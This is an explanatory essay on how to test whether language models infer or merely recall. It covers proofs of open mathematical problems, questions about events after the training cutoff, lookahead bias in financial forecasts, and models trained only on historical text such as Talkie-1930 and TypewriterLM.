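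The same model can be interpolating or extrapolating depending on how we describe its data, and neither result shows whether it reasons. A program could answer every question by copying the answer to the most similar question in its memory. It would do no reasoning, but if we described its data with enough dimensions, nearly all new questions would count as extrapolations. An ordinary calculator adds correctly whether or not the sum lies inside the convex hull of some set of examples. Reasoning depends on how the model gets from the question to the answer, not on where the question lies relative to the training data.

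### Proofs of open problems

A proof that nobody had found before is much stronger evidence of inference. In November 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns the diameter of polytopes, shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. The diameter is the most edges one could need to walk along to get from one corner to another, which is three for a cube.

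Hirsch conjectured in 1957 that the diameter is never more than n − d, where n is the number of sides and d the number of dimensions. For a cube, this limit is 6 − 3, or 3. Francisco Santos disproved the conjecture in 2010 with a polytope whose diameter was about 5% larger than n − d. Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial in n and d, such as n²d, is always an upper limit. Kalai (2026) recalls in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that he led an open online collaboration in 2010 that failed to settle this question. The OpenAI model proved that no polynomial is always an upper limit.

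The answer "false" alone would have been poor evidence of inference, since a model guessing at random would have been right half the time. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that specialists were divided and that most would not have bet on either answer. But the model also produced a proof, which fills a 57-page paper and has passed Lean, a program that checks whether every step follows from earlier steps and accepted axioms. The proof is better evidence of inference, because association could produce a likely word but not 57 pages of steps that fit together.

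The model could not have recalled the proof either, because experts had been looking for one for years and would almost certainly have noticed a published solution. The model also can't have found the answer by trying shapes one after another. Huiberts reports being told by an AI model that the smallest polytope in the proof has 10^(10^19) dimensions. The model no doubt recalled definitions and earlier theorems, but it had to combine them into a new proof.

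The prominence of the problem matters, because a problem can be listed as open even though someone has already solved it. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that was listed as open and that GPT-5.2 Pro helped solve was a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten Erdős problems not previously marked as solved.

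*From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts about 60 contributions in a public register of AI work on Erdős problems that were made with little human help and for which nobody had identified comparable earlier work. For about 25 others, someone found such work afterwards. A reader with a good record of finding earlier solutions searched for one to Erdős problem 728 and found none, but *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) notes that this can't prove that none exists. A model may also reach a known result independently, so an earlier solution shows only that recall was possible.

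Another result from 2026 comes closer to the ideal test, in which a guess from association would give the wrong answer. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI, the prevailing belief was that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. A model that repeated this belief would have been wrong, because an OpenAI model proved in May that better arrangements exist. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) explains that the proof used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics. The parts of the proof were already known, but the model combined them in a new way.

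Successes like these show that models can make difficult inferences, but not how often they succeed. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that OpenAI's October release contained results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems posed to a model, or roughly 9%. It is also unclear what kinds of problem suit models best. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) observed in August that most of the famous problems models had solved were settled by counterexamples, but he warned against reading too much into this, since models also find difficult proofs. Only 21% of the October results were counterexamples.

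It is also sometimes unclear how much people contributed to a model's answer. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI has not disclosed what it asked the model to do or how much its researchers guided the work. If the researchers suggested key ideas, the model made only part of the inference itself.

### Why factual questions are different

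You can check a mathematical proof using only the proof itself and the axioms and earlier theorems it relies on. A factual inference also depends on premises about the world, which may be false or out of date. If a model has stored the wrong birth year for Astrid Lindgren, it can reason correctly and still name the wrong Nobel laureate for the year she was born. A proof checker such as Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that Lindgren was born in 1907.

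Many facts also don't follow from anything else in the training text. If the text neither states nor implies where a woman was born, a model can't deduce her birthplace, however well it reasons. Considering her surname, her school and where her parents lived may improve its guess, but it should still present the answer as a guess.

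## Questions about events after the training cutoff

Many facts are missing from a model's training text because they are too recent. If the text ends in 2025, it can't include the winner of a 2026 election, so a model that names the winner can't have recalled the result. A tester who asks about recent events therefore doesn't have to search the training text, which is usually secret, to check that the answers are missing. But the official cutoff date can be misleading, and a model can answer many of these questions correctly without predicting anything.

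### How to run the test

The test has five steps:

1. Switch off web search, because otherwise the score mostly reflects what the search tool found. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked commercial chatbots five-option questions about that day's BBC news. Accuracy was 89% to 97% with search on and 51% to 61% with it off.
2. Measure the effective cutoff, but choose events from after the official one. The training text may contain a few reports of events between the two dates, so a right answer about those months could be either recall or a guess.
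3. Write questions about dated events. For each one, record when the answer became public, what the answer was at the cutoff, and whether anyone had already announced a change.
4. Match each event with an earlier one of the same kind, such as a by-election from 2026 with one from 2022. Suppose a model names 80% of the earlier winners and 35% of the later ones. The 35% estimates how well it does without having read the result, and the difference of 45 points estimates what recall adds. The two sets must be equally easy to guess, so a safe seat is a poor match for a close race.
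5. Add invented events. If a model describes an invented typhoon in as much detail as a real one from after its cutoff, it probably made up the details of the real one too.

The third step matters because a recent article can lead to a question about an old fact. One of Suzgun and colleagues' questions came from a report that the mayor of Keçiören, a Turkish district, had resigned, but the question was about when Keçiören had separated from neighbouring Altındağ. A model could have learned that date from much older text. Questions like this may help explain why the chatbots scored over 50% without search, when random choice would give 20%. The answer options may also have helped.

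Invented events have to be plausible, just as invented names do. For *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) built 41 networks of fictional events, including elections, tournaments and disasters, set between 2030 and 2035. They had language models generate the events, then checked them by hand and edited about 35% of the people, places and other items. For example, a storm's severity had to match its wind speed, and no two disasters could strike the same place at once. The researchers kept facts that are already public, such as the venue of a scheduled tournament. A tester who borrows such events should leave out questions about those facts, because a model could recall the answers.

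### Why official and effective cutoffs differ

The effective cutoff can be earlier than the official one partly because people keep writing about events after they happen. Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues identified two other reasons in 2024. Most training text comes from crawls of the web, and each new crawl picks up many old pages. Developers remove duplicate pages but often miss copies that differ by a few words, so old versions of a popular page can outnumber the current one.

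The date of a crawl does not reliably show how old its contents are. As Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *DATEDGPT*, a page crawled in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s.

Cheng and colleagues estimated a model's effective cutoff by measuring its perplexity on monthly versions of the same Wikipedia articles. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so their estimate is the month with the lowest perplexity. If a model's average perplexity is 9.4 on versions from early 2018, 8.7 on versions from early 2020 and 9.1 on versions from early 2022, its training text probably resembled the 2020 versions most, even if the developer collected text until 2023.

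The table shows such estimates for five of the 13 models in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | End of training data | Perplexity estimate | Year implied by verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2019 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | February or March 2023 | February or March 2020 | 2022 |
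| RedPajama, 7 billion | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |

The last column comes from a different method. The researchers gave each model the words "In 1960 there", then the same phrase with other years, and compared the probability of a past-tense verb ("was" or "were") with that of a present or future one ("is", "are" or "will"). They took the first year for which the past tense was less likely as the model's current year. Across all 13 models, this year differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity estimates.

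Van Adrichem and colleagues count those 2.71 years as error, which makes sense if the aim is to find out when a developer stopped collecting text. A tester, however, wants to know how current the model's knowledge is. If Llama 3.1 predicts Wikipedia articles from 2019 best, its knowledge of what those articles say may really be out of date. But the estimate doesn't apply to every subject. A larger Llama model whose training data also ended in December 2023 showed signs of recalling share-price movements up to that year.

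It is therefore best to measure the effective cutoff on the same subject as the test. Measuring perplexity requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial developers don't provide. A tester can instead ask similar questions about events in each successive month and see when accuracy falls.

### What a right answer can rest on

A right answer about a later event has five possible explanations:

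- Leakage: Text from after the official cutoff got into training, perhaps in the later stages, which often use newer material. This is the likeliest explanation if the model gives details that nobody could have predicted, such as an exact vote count.
- A published schedule: A model trained on text up to 2025 can say that Los Angeles will host the 2028 Olympics, because the organisers chose the city years earlier.
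- No change: The answer is the same as it was at the cutoff. A model trained up to 2025 would probably still name the right capital of Australia, but it would name Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, a post that Andy Burnham now holds.
- A base rate: Some outcomes are more common than others. If the party that holds a seat wins 70% of by-elections, a model that always names that party will be right 70% of the time.
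- A real forecast: The model combines evidence from before the cutoff to predict better than the base rate, for instance by picking out the seats that are about to change hands.

If a model correctly answers a question about an event after its training cutoff by relying on a schedule, it is recalling the plan. Only a forecast is inference about the event itself. One correct answer is not enough to identify a forecast, so the tester has to compare many predictions with the base rate.

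### A worked example

Suppose a tester asks a model 200 questions about who holds various offices, titles and records. The answers to 120 of them have not changed since the cutoff. The model gets 114 of these right, and 4 of the 80 whose answers have changed. Its score is 118 out of 200, or 59%.

This sounds respectable for questions about events the model has never read about. But a printed list of the last known answers would score 120 out of 200, or 60%. With 0.60 as the guessing rate, the usual correction gives

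k = (0.59 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = −0.025

so the score is no evidence that the model knows anything about what happened after the cutoff. The model got only 5% of the changed answers right.

A second model might get 90 of the unchanged answers and 28 of the 80 changed ones right, which also gives a score of 59%. Changes announced before the cutoff could explain most of those 28. Suppose 25 of the changes had been announced by then, and the model got 22 of them right. It then got only 6 of the other 55 right, or 11%. If naming the best-known rival each time would also have been right in 11% of those cases, there is no sign of leakage or forecasting in this model either.

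The last answer a model knows is often its best guess, and adding a date makes that answer true. "In mid-2025, the prime minister was Keir Starmer" is correct recall. Without the date, the model presents old information as current.

### Separating memory from prediction

Financial researchers often test a forecasting method on past data. With a language model, this can make a worthless method look profitable, because the model's training data may include what happened next. Researchers call this lookahead bias.

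In a paper first drafted in December 2025, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measured it by asking a model about the outcome directly. Their question gives only a company's name, its stock-market symbol and a date, and asks whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Lookahead propensity, or LAP, is

LAP = P(up) + P(down)

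where P is the probability the model gives each answer. A LAP near 1 means that the model commits to a direction, and a LAP near 0 means that it answers "unknown".

For example, Kodak announced on July 28, 2020 that it would receive a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. Its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only the company and the date of the rise, Llama 3.3 70B assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". A correct forecast from the headline about the loan would therefore be weak evidence that the model can judge business news.

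The average LAP was well above zero for years before the model's cutoff in December 2023 and fell almost to zero in the year after it. The researchers then tested whether this memory affected forecasts that the model made from headlines. In simplified form, they fitted

r = a + b₁F + b₂L + b₃FL

where r is the next day's return, F is the model's forecast and L is the LAP. The forecast's effect on the predicted return is b₁ + b₃L. If b₃ is positive, forecasts work better for companies and dates that the model seems to remember, which suggests that memory is helping.

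On average, a one-step improvement in the forecast, such as from neutral to positive, was associated with a return 0.21 percentage points higher. A one-standard-deviation increase in LAP raised this effect by 0.067 points, or about a third. For forecasts of companies' investment spending, the increase was smaller, at about 12%.

LAP counts any commitment, right or wrong, so a model could get a high LAP by guessing that a famous company's shares went up. Gao and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that the direction the model gave without any headline also predicted returns. They also report that b₃ was statistically indistinguishable from zero in 2024, as one would expect if memory had caused the effect. But LAP was close to zero for almost every company that year, so there was little variation to estimate b₃ from.

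Retraining gives a more direct measure. Yan and colleagues trained twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters each, one for every yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2024. The models rated about 61,000 headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. In the fair version, each headline went to the model from the year before it was published, which could not have read what followed. In the other, the 2024 model rated every headline.

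A one-standard-deviation rise in the ratings was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher with the fair model and 0.330 points higher with the 2024 model. Access to future information therefore improved the result by about a sixth. The researchers also split the 2024 model's rating into the fair model's rating and the difference between the two. The paper's headline figure, a premium of 0.264 points, is the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in that difference.

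Some of the gain may have come from the 2024 model being slightly better overall. Its average score on standard tests was 41.8, compared with 39.4 for the 2013 model. Yan and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely because another family of dated models performed about equally well from year to year after 2014. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Malamud and colleagues, 2026) describes that family, which includes models with up to 4 billion parameters and a version for each month from 2013 to 2024. Investment portfolios based on these models performed nearly as well as portfolios based on models trained on data from after the investment dates.

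Most researchers can't retrain a model, so they have to look for signs of memory in an existing one. Izadyar (2026), in *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*, showed GPT-4o about 175,000 economic announcements, such as inflation figures, without their dates. GPT-4o judged whether each would strengthen or weaken a currency. A strategy of buying the currencies with the best ratings and selling those with the worst had a Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its variability, of more than 0.7. Izadyar made four checks for memory:

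- Guessing the year: When GPT-4o had to say which year an announcement came from, fewer than 6% of its guesses were right on average. Random choice among the 29 possible years would give about 3%.
- Comparing cutoffs: GPT-3.5's training text ended in September 2021 and GPT-4o's in October 2023. If GPT-4o had relied on memory, the two models' ratings should have diverged between those dates, but they did not differ significantly. Izadyar acknowledges that two years may be too short to detect a small difference.
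- Recalling correlations: GPT-4o estimated the historical correlation between an economic indicator and the next month's currency returns, 1,000 times for each pair. The estimates varied widely, and their averages missed the true values.
- Trading on hindsight: GPT-4o stated directly whether each currency had risen or fallen in a given month, and Izadyar built a portfolio from the answers. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.91, with the gains concentrated between 2008 and 2023. But the main strategy tended to do slightly worse when this portfolio did better.

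The hindsight portfolio is the most informative check because it shows that GPT-4o remembered something about exchange rates and gives evidence that this memory did not produce the strategy's profits. GPT-4o's failure to guess the years of announcements is weaker evidence, because a model could have learned how currencies responded to inflation in a certain period without being able to date a particular announcement. All four checks could also miss a memory that GPT-4o recalls only when it sees the figures in an announcement.

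A simpler solution is to ask about events whose outcome nobody knows yet. Forecasting questions written in 2023 about the 2024 US election became a test of recall once developers trained models on text from after the election. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested a forecasting system partly on prediction markets that were still open, where people bet on future events. In a modest sample, the system's forecasts were competitive with the market's. The system searches the news and combines several forecasts, so the result doesn't show how well a model can predict from its training text alone. The drawback is that testers have to wait for the outcomes.

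### Telling a model to forget

Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date would be much easier. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested this on DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o with three kinds of question. Some asked directly about a fact that had changed, such as who the US president was. Others asked about words with new meanings, such as "TikTok" with a cutoff around 2010. The third kind asked about consequences of a later event that the question didn't mention. For example, a model told to ignore everything after 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them until 2021 came after the cutoff.

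The instruction worked for about 82.5% of the direct questions and 70% of the words, but only about 19% of the questions about consequences. Two models trained to reason did much better on the questions about consequences, with DeepSeek-R1 succeeding about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about half the time.

*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) improved on the instruction by having the model restate its cutoff and then briefly recall relevant facts from before it. On a selection of the same questions about consequences, this raised GPT-4o's share of correct answers from 50.5% to 66.4%. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step lowered the share to 25.1%, possibly because the steps brought up later events. The same request made almost no difference to gpt-oss-120b, which was already trained to reason.

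Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 whether named historical events had ever occurred, while it pretended that its training cutoff was in the year of the event or up to nine years earlier. Its success rate rose from 72% with the basic instruction to 89.5% with the restatement and recall. But the correct answer was always "no", so the rate would also have risen if the model had just become more likely to say "no".

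Small changes in the instruction also affect how much later information a model reveals. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* that models revealed less when told "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" than when told to assume that it was that day. The instruction also worked better before the question than after it. They then trained two small Qwen models to judge whether an answer contained anything from after a given cutoff. The training reduced leaks in the models' own answers by about 42 and 38 percentage points.

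Instructing a model to pretend that its training ended earlier doesn't remove the later facts from it. When GPT-4o answers "2020" for the Tokyo Olympics, it may be recalling the original plan because it knows the Games were postponed. So a successful answer isn't evidence that the model would have given it in 2018, and a forecast made under a pretended cutoff can still rely on memory of later events.

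### Which year the model treats as current

The current date a model assumes can also affect its answers, because it determines whether the model treats an event as past. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared the year implied by a model's verb tenses with the year it gave when asked. After the first stage of further training, which teaches models to follow instructions, both years were within one year of the end of the data used in that stage. Before that stage, the stated year was much less reliable, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, whose data ended in 2023, gave 2016 on average.

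The stated year and the year implied by verb tense agreed by default but stopped matching when the researchers tried to change them. When models were told that the current year was one of 351 other years, the stated year changed as instructed in 94.6% of cases, but the implied year changed in only 1.7%. Further training on examples with shifted dates moved the implied year to the target in only one of eight models. Directly editing the parameters could change either year, but not both at once. In experiments on the models' internals, the researchers found that the implied year behaved much like a recalled fact, but they found no consistent mechanism behind the stated year.

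Chatbot developers often include the current date in the hidden instructions that precede a conversation. These results suggest that a model can repeat that date correctly and still write as though it were the year its training ended. The evidence is limited to fairly small models and to verbs that follow short phrases, so it doesn't show how often this causes errors in practice. A tester can check for the problem by asking a model whether a recent, well-publicised election has taken place yet, with and without the date in the question.

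### When the chatbot can search

Most people use chatbots that can search the web, so errors about recent events may also come from the search. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Some also gave a rule that applied in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

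An outdated answer can come from the model's memory or from an old web page. Asking the same question every day helps to identify the source. The training text doesn't change overnight, so if an answer is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, the chatbot may have found a different page. But it may also have phrased its search differently, or random variation in its word choice may have changed the answer.

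In a separate test, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims that were circulating online. Several gave misinformation both before and after the charity published articles about the claims. There may have been no good correction to find before publication, but a chatbot that still got the claim wrong afterwards had either failed to find the article or failed to use it.

Suzgun and colleagues traced over 70% of the errors in their news test to retrieval failures, in which a chatbot found the wrong source or no relevant one. When a chatbot found the right source, it usually gave the right answer. Accuracy was 79% for questions in Hindi and 89% to 91% for the other languages. The chatbots often answered Hindi questions from English-language sources, which reported different details, and they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet.

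A user can trace an error by opening the page the chatbot cites. If the page contains the same mistake, the error came from the page. If the page is correct, the chatbot misread it or relied on its training data. The user can also ask again with search off. If both answers give the same outdated fact, it probably came from training.

Search also doesn't protect a user who gets a detail wrong. When Suzgun and colleagues slightly altered facts in their questions, chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on the accurate versions scored 19% to 70%. The worst of them accepted the false detail 64% of the time and made up an answer to fit it.

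## Models trained only on old text

A modern model told to pretend it is 1911 still contains later facts, but a model trained only on text from before 1911 contains none, unless later text leaked into its training data. Without such a leak, the model must have inferred or guessed any correct answer about a later event, perhaps with the help of a prediction in the old text.

Financial researchers also train models with yearly cutoffs, but those cutoffs are recent. If the cutoff is a century old, a tester can ask about a hundred years of known outcomes and about whole subjects that didn't exist at the time, such as computer programming.

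Disguising the question is a poor substitute for training a model only on old text. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a modern 20-billion-parameter model had to say which of two theories reinterpreted the other's findings. Three of the five pairs came from the history of science, and the researchers made up the other two. The model was right 87% of the time with the original names and 48% with arbitrary ones, when chance was 50%. But even with arbitrary names, it always recognised Einstein's relativity from the formula. Accuracy on the made-up pairs also fell, from 83% to 25%, so the names must have done more than remind the model of history.

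### Talkie-1930 and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie* (April 2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford presented Talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a second model of the same design on modern web text, using the same amount of computation.

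A test of how Talkie handled events after its training cutoff measured its surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Surprise, like perplexity, is higher for text to which the model assigns a lower probability. Average surprise rose after the cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Some of this rise may come from new words and names, not from the events themselves. A sentence about a television broadcast would be harder for Talkie to predict than one about a coronation, even if both events were equally foreseeable.

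On standard tests, Talkie did about as well as its twin at basic language understanding and arithmetic but worse on knowledge. Many of the knowledge questions required facts from after 1930, and removing those questions roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest of the gap comes from errors in the scanned text and differences in the subjects the text covers.

The scanning errors are severe. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "emerald green" became "e^merald ^reen". In controlled experiments, models trained on text from conventional scanning software performed only 30% as well as models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning of the text raised this to about 70%.

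The researchers also gave a series of old-text models and their modern twins a standard test of programming in Python, a language released in 1991. Each model saw a few example programs in the prompt and had 100 tries at each problem. The old-text models solved far fewer problems than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct solutions were either very simple one-line programs, such as one that adds two numbers, or small changes to an example in the prompt.

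In the best case, the prompt included a function that encoded a message by moving every letter five places forward in the alphabet. The model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. The model could not have recalled the program, but books from before 1931 explain ciphers and subtraction, so it may have combined that knowledge with the example. However, a model that copies an example with small random changes might also produce the minus sign once in 100 tries. How often the model made this change would be better evidence than a single success.

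### Surprise and recall on either side of 1913

TypewriterLM, from June 2026, has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained it on 54 billion tokens, almost all from books in Harvard's library. They tested it on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines, giving it a description of each event with its year and measuring surprise in bits per byte:

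BPB = NLL / (ln 2 × bytes)

NLL is the sum of −ln p over the tokens of the description and year, and "bytes" is the length of that text. An ordinary English letter takes one byte. A 40-byte text with an NLL of 55.45 scores 2 bits per byte, as if the model had given each byte a probability of 1/4. Dividing by bytes makes models comparable even if they split text into tokens differently.

TypewriterLM's surprise averaged 1.235 bits per byte on descriptions of events up to its cutoff and 1.604 on descriptions of later ones. For a 60-byte description, that difference makes the text about 4.6 million times less probable. Talkie's average rose from 1.138 to 1.605 around its own cutoff. Llama 3.1, a modern model, had roughly flat surprise over the same centuries, which suggests that later events are not simply harder to predict. The old-text models' surprise began rising shortly before their official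 cutoffs, suggesting that their effective cutoffs were slightly earlier.

Luo and colleagues then asked the models what each event was and when it happened. They kept 1,744 questions that a modern Gemini model could answer, and used the same model to grade the replies. A strict success required the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question, while a relaxed success required only the correct information. The table shows success rates for events before and after each model's cutoff.

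| Model | Before, strict | Before, relaxed | After, strict | After, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, base version | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Talkie-1930, trained for conversation | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base version | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, trained on 287,860 question-answer pairs | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The low success rates after the cutoff are only limited evidence that no later text leaked into the training data, because the models also failed on most events they could have read about. If TypewriterLM's training text had covered the 1,168 later events as well as the earlier ones, the model would have had about 72 strict successes, at a rate of 6.2%. It had about one, so the training text probably contains some material about later events, but far less than about earlier ones. The relaxed successes are weaker evidence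 of leakage, since a model can sometimes guess an event's outcome from its description.

### How later text gets in

Luo and colleagues traced some of the leaks to library catalogues. TypewriterLM generated a statement that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably drawn from a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*. That series began in 1882, and the catalogue can date a whole series by its first volume, so later volumes passed the filter. An earlier version of the model generated a description of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of a congressional journal that began in 1789.

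Libraries and websites add text to old documents, such as ownership stamps and donors' names. One model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". A later edition of an old book may also have a modern introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues found that modern scanning systems, which use AI models to read the page, sometimes inserted present-day facts into old text, so they used older software even though it makes more mistakes.

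The filter on Talkie's training data still missed some later material. An earlier, 7-billion-parameter version of the model named Franklin D. Roosevelt as the US president in 1936. That could have been a good guess, since Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930 and a possible candidate. But the model also named the Agricultural Adjustment Act, which nobody could have guessed, although it dated the act to 1935 instead of 1933. The 13-billion-parameter version knew some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

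Modern knowledge can also enter when a model is trained to answer questions, because the usual examples come from living people or modern models. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from etiquette manuals, encyclopedias and similar old books. But they then used Claude models to grade Talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, and after this training the smaller version of Talkie wrote in the style of online lists.

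Luo and colleagues more strictly rejected any training answer containing a word that wasn't in the historical passage it was based on, with small allowances for common function words, word forms and scanning errors. Modern models still helped write or select the questions.

Conversation training seems to have taught Talkie few modern facts. It raised the model's strict recall of earlier events from 2.9% to 34.5%, but strict recall of later events stayed at zero. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from learning how to answer questions.

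### What a rise in surprise measures

Old Chinese books are harder to date because the main digital collections don't record when each text was written. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, initially dated many books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines. This assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. When given a list of emperors' reign names ending with the one in use in 1840, the resulting model's top prediction was the first character of the next reign's name, and that reign began in 1851.

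Liu then redated the books and trained a new model, with 983 million parameters, on 12,262 of them. A further search still found later material, including 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in one medical classic. None of Liu's tests of the model would have revealed this material. Only one test, the list of reign names, had exposed the first model's much worse contamination. A model can therefore pass several leakage tests and still have been trained on later text.

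Liu also investigated what makes surprise rise by comparing two smaller models. They had the same training text, except that one also received court records and books from after the cutoff, which added 2.7% to the text. Liu divided each model's surprise at dated historical passages by that of a modern model, then compared passages about events after 1840 with those about events up to 1820. The ratio was 33% higher for the later events without the extra text and 16% higher with it. The two models' ratios were almost identical for events up to the 1810s, then diverged in the 1820s, where the added court records begin.

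The rise therefore shows how much of each period's record was in a model's training text, and it need not start at the official cutoff. Even for the 1840 models, the boundary was closer to 1820, because the court compiled its records of the 1821–1850 reign only in 1856. Later writers' prose may also raise the surprise of a model trained on old text, whatever they describe. One of Liu's models was trained without Qing dynasty books, which cover most of the period from 1644. Its surprise was also 9% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820, although its training text covered neither period.

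A model with an early cutoff can also supply a guessing baseline. Educated people in old China had a courtesy name, often related in meaning to their given name. Liu had models choose each person's courtesy name from four options. The 983-million-parameter model was right for 82.4% of people who died before 1800 and 34.8% of people born in 1840 or later, whose names it should never have read. Random choice would give 25%, so the related meanings probably account for much of the extra ten points. With 0.348 as the guessing rate, the usual correction gives

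k = (0.824 − 0.348) / (1 − 0.348) = 0.73

so the model knew about 73% of the earlier names. This assumes that the later names are as easy to guess as the earlier ones. A modern model with 7 billion parameters scored 73.4% on the earlier group and 66.3% on the later one, so the later names may be slightly harder, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Bitcoin as ritual jade

In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (April 2026), Chen, Lian and colleagues tested a 318-million-parameter model trained only on classical Chinese, China's written language until the early 20th century. Asked "What is Bitcoin?", the model produced a fluent passage about the jade that feudal lords and envoys presented at court. The last character of the Chinese word for Bitcoin means "currency" today, but in ancient texts it refers to ceremonial gifts, so the answer looks like a guess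 based on that character.

The model's perplexity was 4,204 on the question and 4,304 on "What is the internet?", compared with an average of 229 on ordinary classical prompts. In these two cases, high perplexity indicated unfamiliar material, even though the model answered without expressing doubt.

Perplexity was an unreliable guide to whether the model had read about a topic, because it depended heavily on how unusual the string of characters was. A question about artificial intelligence scored only 65, and one about outer space scored 29.5. Both used an old formula, "Someone asked: what is …? The answer was:", whose familiar words bring down the average. "Can a cat be emperor?" scored 67 with the same formula. "Can water burn?" scored 2,420 without it, although water and fire are not modern subjects.

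Perplexity separated real events from invented ones better when averaged over many similar prompts. Chen and colleagues wrote 92 prompts about real historical events, 92 about invented events and 92 in which real people did invented things. Average perplexity was 31, 75 and 133 respectively, but individual scores overlapped. A prompt about a star that fell to earth and turned into a giant scored 21.7, lower than the 27.1 for a real military campaign against the Turks.

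The model used expressions of doubt in 8.3% of its answers to familiar questions but only 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar ones. In classical texts, "this foolish minister does not know" is often a courtesy before a confident answer, and the model probably copied the habit. The difference is uncertain because it comes from seven stages of a single training run. The model also had no training in declining questions, so its behaviour doesn't show how a modern chatbot would respond. As Liu notes, nobody dated the books it was trained on, so it is a better test of unfamiliar topics than of any particular cutoff.

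### Deriving general relativity

DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has proposed a much harder test. As Levine and colleagues describe it, a model trained on text up to 1911 would have to discover general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports that Hassabis suggests an "Einstein Test" for recognising artificial general intelligence, which he expects within two to three years.

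If a model passed Hassabis's test and its training data contained no later text, that would be very strong evidence of inference, because a guess from association would be most unlikely to produce the theory's precise equations. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models could not pass. He thinks a model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's premises but could not arrive at the premises themselves, because too few observations pointed to them. The test would directly address whether a model can arrive at such premises. Recent computer-checked proofs of open problems don't settle this, since they start from accepted axioms.

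The choice of training texts would affect how much a model had to discover. By 1911, Einstein had already proposed that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent and had predicted that gravity bends light. Mathematicians had also published much of the geometry he later used. Most of this work was in German or French, so a model like Talkie, trained mainly on English text, might lack some of these ideas.

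The question could also hint at the answer. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests giving the model observations from before relativity and rules that a theory must satisfy. But a tester who picks out the small unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit already knows that it matters, while a physicist in 1911 had to choose among many puzzles. A single footnote about curved space, added later, could spoil the test in the same way.

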